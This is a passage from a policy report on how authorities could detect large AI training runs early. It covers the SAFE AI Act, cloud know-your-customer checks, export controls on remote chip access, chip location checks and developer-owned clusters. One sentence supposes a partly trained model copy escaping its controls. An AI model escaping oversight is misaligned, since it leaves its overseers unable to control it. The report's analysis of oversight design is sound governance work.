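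Approval before release is a strong check on what reaches the public, but it comes too late to affect the training run, because the developer applies only when it has a model to release. A developer that keeps the model for its own research may never need to apply. The requirement could also give a laboratory with a breakthrough another reason to keep the model internal, where staff could use it without waiting for permission.

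Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. It is the strongest of the three bills and the only one with formal support from both parties. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use.

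This would close much of the gap that the other rules leave for models that stay inside the company. The company would have to bring in the evaluators by the end of training, before its own staff could use the model. An evaluator who was in the building every day would probably learn much sooner that the company had stopped dozens of experiments to free the cluster for one run. The benefit would depend on whether evaluators could see the company's plans for its chips or only the models it handed over for testing.

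The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to development, most obviously compute. For instance, CAISI could make a company agree to notify it before starting any run more than three times the size of its previous largest. Unlike the thresholds now in force, such a limit would depend on the developer's own earlier runs, so it would apply equally to a laboratory going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and to one going from 10^26 to 10^27. CAISI would still need access to the company's compute records to check compliance.

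The government could act faster in an emergency. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with civil penalties for violations. That wording fits a finished model that is attacking computer networks better than a partly trained, untested one. To stop a training run, an official would have to argue that the danger was already immediate, perhaps because an intermediate copy had escaped its controls or the company intended to use the model as soon as it was ready.

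The Commerce Secretary would get this emergency power almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. Until those measures began, the secretary could order a halt but would have no regular way of learning that a run had begun. Under Biden's proposal, by contrast, BIS would have received reports but had no power to act on them. A short reporting duty that began on the day the bill became law would make the emergency power far more useful, and BIS has already written most of the text.

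None of the bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the bills' chances of a vote, but Trump could still veto them. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its present form in March 2027 and Trump signed it, most of its provisions would take effect in September 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and at that rate it would grow about elevenfold in those 18 months.

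## Know-your-customer checks by cloud providers

Most of the rules described so far rely on developers to report their own training runs. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can also notice an undeclared run. The provider decides which machines the customer gets and how they are linked, and it bills for the hours used. It therefore knows when a customer has 20,000 linked chips for five months, even if the customer doesn't say why it wants them.

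Lawyers use the term infrastructure as a service (IaaS) for rented computing on which customers run software of their own choice. Proposals to use IaaS providers to give warning of large training runs borrow from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify their clients' identities, identify their ultimate owners and report suspicious activity. The United States has no general KYC requirement for cloud providers, although data centres that supply "significant" computing to Chinese companies have needed a licence for their advanced chips since November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

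### What providers already know

The best account of current practice is *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, early 2024), which draws on interviews with six commercial providers and the privacy policies of large clouds (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and firms that specialise in renting out AI chips (CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and FluidStack). Providers typically collect customers' legal names, payment details, tax numbers, identity documents and the IP addresses they log in from. Collecting this information doesn't verify it, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of it.

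Billing records are much harder to fake, because customers can't alter them. Providers also measure the traffic between machines, and some record how hard each chip is working. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data, and some sell "confidential computing" services that make this technically impossible. Even then, they know how many chips the customer has and for how long.

Cloud providers scrutinize large customers more than small ones for commercial reasons. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, and that the provider may already investigate the buyer to make sure it will be paid. At the time, no law required American providers to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. A salesperson may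 well know that a laboratory is about to start a huge training run, but has no duty to tell the government.

### Counting chip-hours

Egan and Heim propose using these commercial records as a warning system. The government would set a threshold in FLOP, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers would convert each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and keep a running total, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. By the time a customer reached 100 per cent, the provider must have verified the customer's identity, its owners and the general purpose of its work, or cut off its access.

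A customer who rents 20,000 H100s and uses them all for one training run consumes 480,000 chip-hours a day. At 40 per cent utilisation, each chip-hour provides 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Biden's order, needs about 69 million chip-hours and lasts 145 days. The provider may not know the utilisation. If it assumes that the chips always run at full speed, it will overestimate the compute used by a factor of 2.5.

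| | Provider assumes 40% utilisation | Provider assumes full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at 50% | Day 72 | Day 29 |
| Warning at 80% | Day 116 | Day 46 |
| Count reaches 10^26 FLOP | Day 145 | Day 58 |
| Run actually ends | Day 145 | Day 145 |

The full-speed count is less accurate but gives a much earlier warning. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the 50 per cent warning would come after a week even at 40 per cent utilisation. A provider that acts on the order can see on the day of signing that the customer could pass the threshold, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the contract.

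These warnings go to the provider. Egan and Heim propose that the provider tell the government only about "high-risk" customers, such as companies on a US trade blacklist or with unclear funding. An ordinary American laboratory would pass the identity check and start training, and the government might never hear of it. But one of their suggested risk factors is a request for far more computing than developers typically use for the most advanced models. That would alert the government to an exceptionally large order from any customer, if the provider had to report it within a day or two.

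Counting chip-hours works best for a new customer. A laboratory that has rented 20,000 chips for two years to run experiments and serve its users passed the threshold long ago, and its chip-hours stay the same when it moves all the chips to one training run. Heim and colleagues describe a customer's total as an upper limit on the size of any single job, but the total doesn't show when that job began. To detect the change, the provider has to look at how the customer is using the chips. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy with little traffic to the outside internet, whereas serving users requires constant communication with them. Classifiers can tell the two apart in tests, but researchers have not shown that they work against a customer trying to fool them.

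Heim and colleagues suggest that anyone renting a cluster large enough for frontier training should first tell the provider what it is for. The provider would compare this declaration with its own readings and ask questions if they didn't match. The provider could also refuse access to the chips until the customer proved that it had notified the government of the run. If the run broke the rules, the provider could slow it down or stop it.

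Unlike the other channels, cloud providers can stop a customer's training run by ending access to the rented cluster, as they already do when customers break their terms of service. To stop a run in a developer's own building, a regulator needs the developer to obey. Egan and Heim want the government to be able to order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer who violates the know-your-customer scheme.

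### The US proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department drafted customer-identification rules for cloud providers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rules combined requirements from two presidential orders with different aims. Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, required the department to make providers identify foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models.

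The Department of Commerce's proposed rule would have required each American cloud provider to have a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to verify the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who controls the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. Providers would also have had to describe every year the tools they used to detect relevant training runs, according to the full text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A provider with a good enough programme against hacking could have been exempted from the identity checks, but not from reporting training runs.

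Foreign resellers, which rent American computing and sell it on, are a weak point because the American company may never deal with the final customer. The proposal required American providers to ensure that their resellers ran the same checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed a problem had to end the relationship within 30 days.

A provider had to report training when it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of hosting and cloud companies, noted with concern that knowledge included awareness of a high probability of such a transaction. A provider that rented 20,000 tightly linked chips to a foreign AI laboratory therefore could not have escaped the duty by not asking what the chips were for.

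The provider had 15 days to report. A reseller had 15 days to tell the provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. In one of the proposal's examples, signing the contract already counts as the transaction, so a customer who books a cluster months in advance would give the government months of warning. If the customer signs and starts a run of 10^26 FLOP on the same day, at 40 per cent utilisation, the latest permitted report gives the following warning times:

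| Chips rented | Length of run | Warning time, direct customer | Warning time, through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 145 days | 130 days | 115 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 14 days | −1 day |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | −12 days | −27 days |

For an existing customer, the 15 days would start only when the rental terms changed or the provider learned of the run. If a laboratory moved chips it already rented from one job to another, its contract might not change, and the start of the 15 days would then depend on how closely the provider was monitoring the chips' use.

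The report was well designed for early warning. It included the estimated compute, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's identity and security practices. The European Commission's guidelines call for the compute but not the dates. The department could ask follow-up questions, which the provider had another 15 days to answer.

But the proposal set no minimum model size. The department would define one later in "interpretive rules", so a provider reading the draft couldn't tell whether a run of 10^24 FLOP would count.

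The proposal's power to cut customers off was also poorly suited to training runs. The Commerce Secretary could impose "special measures" that banned or restricted accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers in a particular country, but only on the grounds of malicious cyber activity. Training a large model was not enough. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, longer than the 145-day run in the example. The department could recommend other steps to a provider after a compliance review, and a worried provider could drop the customer voluntarily.

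The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental in the example would cost about $140 million. A provider that failed to report it could therefore owe $280 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53. A person who deliberately broke the rules could also go to prison for up to 20 years.

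### The proposal's status in 2026

None of this is in force. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. There is no sign that the department has finalised or withdrawn it since. Trump revoked Biden's order, which contained the instruction behind the training reports.

The 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, is still in effect. In March 2026, a presidential notice in the Federal Register extended the underlying national emergency over foreign cyberattacks for another year and listed the order among the measures taken under it. The Commerce Department therefore still has instructions to write identity rules, but it has been slow. It first asked for comments in September 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and published a draft more than two years later. Until there is a final rule, the order does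 not require providers to check anyone. If the department finished only the part of the draft that rests on the 2021 order, it would learn who was renting chips but would receive no reports on training.

### The industry's objections

BSA (2024), a trade association of software companies including Microsoft and Oracle, supported KYC in principle but argued that the training reports would break the Stored Communications Act. This privacy law generally forbids providers to give customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The objection is serious because the Commerce Department was relying on presidential orders, whereas banks' duty to report on their clients rests on an act of Congress. But the privacy interest is weaker than it sounds because, as Heim and colleagues point out, the scheme concerns a few large companies and privacy law mainly protects individuals.

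To get around the problem, BSA suggested that foreign customers report to the government themselves when they use a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, and that the provider only check that they have done so. This is close to the proof of notification that Heim and colleagues describe, and it would probably work better than the department's draft. The customer knows the planned size of the run, and if the provider withholds the chips until it sees the proof, the customer has to give notice before training. A customer who already has the chips could still start without telling anyone.

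Both trade associations also said that providers can't see what their customers are doing. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers can't monitor workloads across their servers and would have to take the customer's word. Providers largely can't see a customer's code and data, so the objection is fair for some of the draft's questions, such as whether anyone had stolen the customer's model weights in the past four years. It is much less convincing for the size of a run. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have all published research on the workloads in their own clusters, and the providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed often collected such data already. A web-hosting company may have no tools for this, but it couldn't host a very large run because it doesn't have 20,000 AI chips.

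To find its foreign customers, a provider would have to check all its customers, including people who want to host a blog. The department expected each check to take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each review and took 31 to 210 days. Even a fraction of that would be far too much for millions of small accounts. Egan and Heim would avoid most of this cost by reserving thorough checks for the few customers near a high threshold, where a $4,500 review would add very little to a bill of $140 million.

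The length of the reviews is a bigger problem than their price. BSA asked the department to let customers use their accounts before providers finished checking their identities. This is sensible for a small business, but a new customer with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days. For rentals of that size, the provider would have to complete the check before giving access.

The trade associations warned that customers would leave for foreign providers that ask fewer questions. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen if the United States acted alone. In the short term, customers who wanted tens of thousands of advanced chips would have had few alternatives, since American companies owned most of the world's large data centres in 2023 and the proposal covered their foreign branches. In the longer term, Egan and Heim want other countries to adopt the same checks, as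 they did for banks through an international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also quoted a committee of presidential advisers, which concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The advisers may well be right about hackers, who need only a few cheap servers and a plausible false name. Renting 20,000 chips under a false name is much harder, because the provider will negotiate the contract and want to know that the customer can pay for five months.

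### Work divided among providers

A customer could divide a training run among several providers so that none of them sees the whole, and advances in distributed training are making this easier. Banks have long had a similar problem. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some clients responded by breaking large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress eventually made a crime. A company might also rent through several subsidiaries, which is one reason for providers to look for the beneficial owners.

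Researchers broadly agree that a single provider can't reliably detect a training run split across several providers, but that the providers could do so by combining their records. Egan and Heim propose a channel for providers to compare their large customers. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, would let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Competition law is an obstacle because regulators don't normally want rivals to discuss their customers. But US competition authorities have said companies may share information about cyber threats, and Egan and Heim think a carefully designed scheme could get similar treatment.

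Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud provider that joined an industry group for sharing data about abuse would have had a better chance of an exemption from the identity checks, although the group's purpose was to catch hackers.

A simpler option would be for each provider to send its largest customers' totals to one government office, which would add them up. Competitors would not need to talk to one another, and Heim and colleagues also consider it crucial to standardise and combine reports. BSA's objection about customer records would still apply, so this option would probably need a new law. Neither group of researchers tested its idea on real billing data, so it is unknown how many divided runs such an office would find or how many innocent customers it would flag. The totals would also have to arrive every few days to be useful against a month-long run.

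### American customers and companies with their own chips

The US proposal covered only foreign customers. If a provider established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rule required nothing further. An American laboratory renting 100,000 chips from an American provider would not have triggered a report, though many of the largest training runs are of this kind. Biden's separate quarterly reporting requirement would have covered American developers, but it relied on their own accounts. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the checks to domestic customers above a high threshold, so that the government could compare what the developer reported with what the provider sold.

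Such a comparison is less useful when the cloud provider has a financial stake in its customer. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing to it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Such a provider has little reason to report an ambiguous run, so the duty to report would have to be clear and the penalties for not reporting substantial.

None of the US government's proposed KYC rules covers a company that trains on its own chips, because that company isn't a cloud provider's customer. Egan and Heim leave the question open and think the president would probably need to issue a new order to include such companies. Heim and colleagues would give them the same duties as cloud providers, so that a technology company couldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. Meta, for example, which runs its computing mainly for its own use, would have to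 keep the same records and report its own researchers' runs. An inspector could examine those records later, but the first warning would still have to come from the company itself.

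## Training at foreign sites and export controls on remote access

A laboratory that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent them abroad. The United States began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, but for the next four years a Chinese company could lawfully train on the same chips in a third country, and no US rule required anyone to report the training. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule controls who can use the chips, so it provides only indirect warning of a training run.

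### Why renting did not count as exporting

Export rules traditionally apply to goods, software and technical data that cross a border or change hands, but a customer who rents a chip never receives it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its rules did not cover providing computing power through a grid or cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

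In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that anyone shipping advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence since November 2023, even for sites outside China. A Beijing laboratory therefore could not freely equip its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent someone else's.

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. It is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The suspicion is unconfirmed, and renting out chips was not in itself illegal at the time.

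There is clearer evidence of how much Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, depends on foreign chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. This strongly suggests that a large part of its development work takes place abroad.

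### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, along with controls on the weights of some advanced models. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), a chip industry trade group that includes Nvidia, objected that the country-by-country quotas covered mainstream products regardless of what buyers used them for or how large their clusters were. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

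Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the new administration applied many of the same know-your-customer requirements case by case and promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for licences in certain Middle Eastern countries. If those requirements cover large training runs, the US government may already get some notice of runs in the Gulf, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell.

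The January 2026 rule that let some chips into China itself also includes know-your-customer checks. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and for chips of similar or lower performance. The buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list remote users from China and certain other countries. BIS learns from this list who expects to use the chips, but not when one of those users starts a large run.

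The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips much as it controls shipments. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it, and like other pending bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The rule in force since November 2026

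BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Hong Kong. It doesn't regulate the renting of computing power directly. The location of a customer's ultimate parent also counts, so a Beijing laboratory can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

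Suppose an operator in Japan buys 20,000 H100s to serve Japanese companies. Its supplier needs no licence under the new control. A few months later, a Beijing laboratory asks to rent 2,000 of the chips. Their combined performance is well above the threshold of 12 million TPP, so the operator must now get a licence, even though the chips never leave the building. According to Morrison Foerster, such a change of use needs new permission under the rule, whether or not the operator took part in the original export.

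The operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing the order between linked sites in Tokyo and Osaka. BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. If the laboratory rented 500 chips at each of two linked sites, the combined total would exceed the threshold even though neither site would alone.

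The duty depends on what the supplier or operator knows. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, as in the 2024 proposal for cloud providers, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. An honest operator would therefore probably identify a large Chinese laboratory. A front company with a plausible Singaporean owner would be harder to spot, particularly if it had previously rented chips for other purposes.

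Data centres that already supplied significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule's stated consequence for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants. At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer who had 20,000 H100s when the rule took effect could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in those 90 days, and one with 100,000 could perform 3 × 10^26.

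Under a separate requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS sees a higher risk in these countries that buyers will divert chips to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported. The reports are due monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

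### Converting 12 million TPP into training time

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP (speed times bit length) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Counting 8-bit operations gives the same result, because the chip is twice as fast at half the length. The threshold therefore corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Anyone planning a sudden large run would need a far bigger cluster:

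| H100s rented | Multiple of the BIS threshold | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 760 | 1 | Just over a year |
| 5,000 | 7 | 58 days |
| 20,000 | 26 | 14.5 days |
| 100,000 | 132 | 2.9 days |

The low threshold makes it difficult to hide a large run by spreading it over many sites. A laboratory could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence. But it would need more than 140 operators to assemble 100,000 chips, and training across so many sites would be extremely inefficient. Connecting the sites might also make them count as linked data centres, although BIS would have to decide whether this applies when a customer makes its own connections between rented machines.

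BIS could raise the threshold tenfold without losing much warning of sudden runs, since 7,600 H100s would still need 38 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. But it also has reason to keep the threshold low, because it wants to stop Chinese companies from running finished models for military or intelligence purposes, and running a model can take far fewer chips than training one.

### What BIS learns, and when

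For a Chinese laboratory that wants a new cluster abroad, the rule is stricter than any in the EU or the American states. The cluster's operator must apply to BIS before the laboratory gets access, and BIS can refuse. BIS therefore gets notice before training starts, and a slow review doesn't reduce the warning time because the laboratory has to wait for the decision.

Once BIS has granted a licence, it is in a much weaker position to learn of a large training run. Suppose it lets a Chinese company rent 100,000 H100s in Japan to serve customers in Asia. The company later moves all of them to a training run, which passes 10^25 FLOP within three days. The customer, operator, chips and building stay the same. BIS would know who had the cluster and where it was, which would help if it received a tip, but the general rule does not appear to require anyone to report the run.

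BIS could fix this by adding conditions to the licences, which it decides individually. It already does so for licences elsewhere. For example, it could require the operator to report within a day whenever a Chinese customer uses more than half of a large cluster for a single job. This condition would cover only licensed customers, but they are the ones BIS worries about most.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" is more worrying for sudden runs. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or videos to show, and BIS doesn't consider the systems the same kind of security threat. A large Chinese video company could therefore hold thousands of chips abroad for recommendations without a licence. If those chips are suitable for training a language model, the company could switch them to training at short notice. The new use would require a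 licence, but BIS would find out only if the operator noticed the switch and reported it.

Even when BIS finds out about a run, it can't shut down a computer in Johor. It can threaten the operator's future supply of chips, put the companies involved on its blacklist (the Entity List), or ask the host government to step in. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter chip licensing. These threats may well persuade an operator to cut off a customer, which cloud providers can do within minutes. But the run will stop before it finishes only if the operator takes the threat seriously within days.

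### Runs outside the rule

The largest omission, which is deliberate, is training by American companies at their own foreign sites. An American company that trains at its own site in Norway or Japan isn't a Chinese customer, so the remote-access control doesn't apply to it. In the five higher-risk countries, the monthly reports would help BIS keep track of how many chips American companies are sending there. But the reports cover shipments, so a run on chips that arrived last year wouldn't appear in them. Most companies from allied countries are left out too. A French or Japanese laboratory could do a run of 10^26 FLOP at home, and BIS would have no record beyond the original chip sale.

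Chinese companies can also use chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei. BIS claims wide authority over foreign chips made with American technology, and the November rule keeps that claim worldwide. But a Chinese laboratory that installs Chinese chips at a foreign site has no American supplier to question it and would be unlikely to apply for an American licence.

Smuggled chips are recorded just as poorly. PBS News (December 2026) reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* that Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips. There is no official count. For a sudden run, the total matters less than how many chips end up in one place. Ten thousand chips in small lots across China can do little together, but in one well-connected building they could reach 10^25 FLOP in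 29 days. US export records would show those chips somewhere else or not at all.

The rule does not cover training inside China because the chips are already there. Chinese companies have H100-class chips they bought, legally or not, the H200s that BIS has licensed since January, and a growing supply of domestic chips. American officials would have to rely on intelligence, published research or the finished model to learn of a training run there.

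China requires reports mainly on AI services offered to the public. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The measures set no compute threshold, and they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore finish a very large run and use the model internally without filing anything under the measures.

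That probably understates what the Chinese government knows. State-owned telecoms companies operate many of China's large data centres, and officials can ask a laboratory what it is doing. Foreign governments would not benefit from this, because no known arrangement obliges China to tell anyone else about a training run.

### Doubts about enforcement and the industry's objections

BIS depends heavily on operators to check their customers, and it can't inspect a foreign data centre without cooperation from the operator or the host government. It has also been reluctant to interrupt clusters that are already running. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the May 2026 guidance let data centres that might have received chips without a proper licence keep using them until further notice. That spared innocent customers a sudden shutdown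 but left any unlicensed clusters available for training.

BIS may also not fully understand its own rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen another BIS rule with outside authors. BIS officials must now decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system, but they may not have chosen those terms.

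Industry lawyers question parts of BIS's legal reasoning. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the status of earlier data centre deals "contestable", and urges companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Both could change, as BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027. BIS left its 2009 opinion partly in place, and Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud computing without abolishing it. An operator that had owned its chips for years could therefore argue that renting them to a new customer transfers nothing. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a much better answer to that argument.

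### Checking where chips are

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips after export, as a way to find smuggled chips. Possible methods include data centre inspections, signed company statements and location signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

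A chip's location can be checked by measuring how quickly it responds to a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip is still in the region, because a reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence, since the network may be busy, and the method fails if a smuggler can extract the key and use it on another machine.

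Location checks would help an authority keep an accurate list of who could start a large run. They wouldn't detect a run, because a chip in Singapore sends the same reply whether it is training a model or serving customers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that they could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this or put anything in writing. Foster's account is plausible because measuring the delay of a signed reply is simple in principle, but a large trial would be better evidence than either side's claims.

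The bill's schedule is slow for AI development. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the first requirement, which the department could satisfy with "periodic" inspections alone. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that operators could move chips before an inspector arrived unless visits were random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors use random visits for the same reason. The requirement also applies when a company exports or transfers a chip, so it seems to leave out chips already installed abroad.

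The Chip Security Act may become law as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congressional leaders want to add three chip bills to the final text, a plan that Beijing denounced in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on 3 December and was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not yet published the final text.

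Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The ban would slow the growth of clusters inside China but give Chinese laboratories a stronger reason to rent or smuggle the chips. If Trump signs the package in December 2026 with the committee's deadline intact, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to require location checks on newly exported chips.

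## Clusters that developers own: what can be seen from outside

When a developer trains on its own chips, no cloud provider can notice or stop the run, and no American rule in force requires the developer to declare a large cluster. An authority will hear of the run only if the developer or an employee reports it, or if someone infers it from outside the building. Outsiders can find out where a cluster is and roughly how many chips it holds, but they can learn much less about what the chips are doing.

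### Who owns the chips

The five companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google has the most, with around a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that about three-quarters of Google's share is on chips it designed itself.

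The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest American developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mainly its parent's |
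| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mainly its parent's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mainly its own |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely say which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) often derives its figures from a company's power capacity or spending. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are the hardest to estimate, since outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and the rest of the business.

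Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can therefore start a very large run without asking another company for computing capacity. So can Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models. The group may grow, since Anthropic was reportedly planning to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

A single site is now enough for a very large training run. The table below uses capacities from Epoch AI's *Data centers*, as of November 2026, and assumes 40 per cent utilisation.

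| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 2.6 days |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 2.8 days |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 3.5 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 3.8 days |
| Pryor (North) | Google | 637,000 | 4.5 days |

New Carlisle is still the largest by power, at 1,037 megawatts, but Colossus 2 gets more computing out of less electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Oracle rents Abilene to OpenAI, and Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, so at least one other company could notice a large training run at each of those two sites.

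### Orders, permits and power connections

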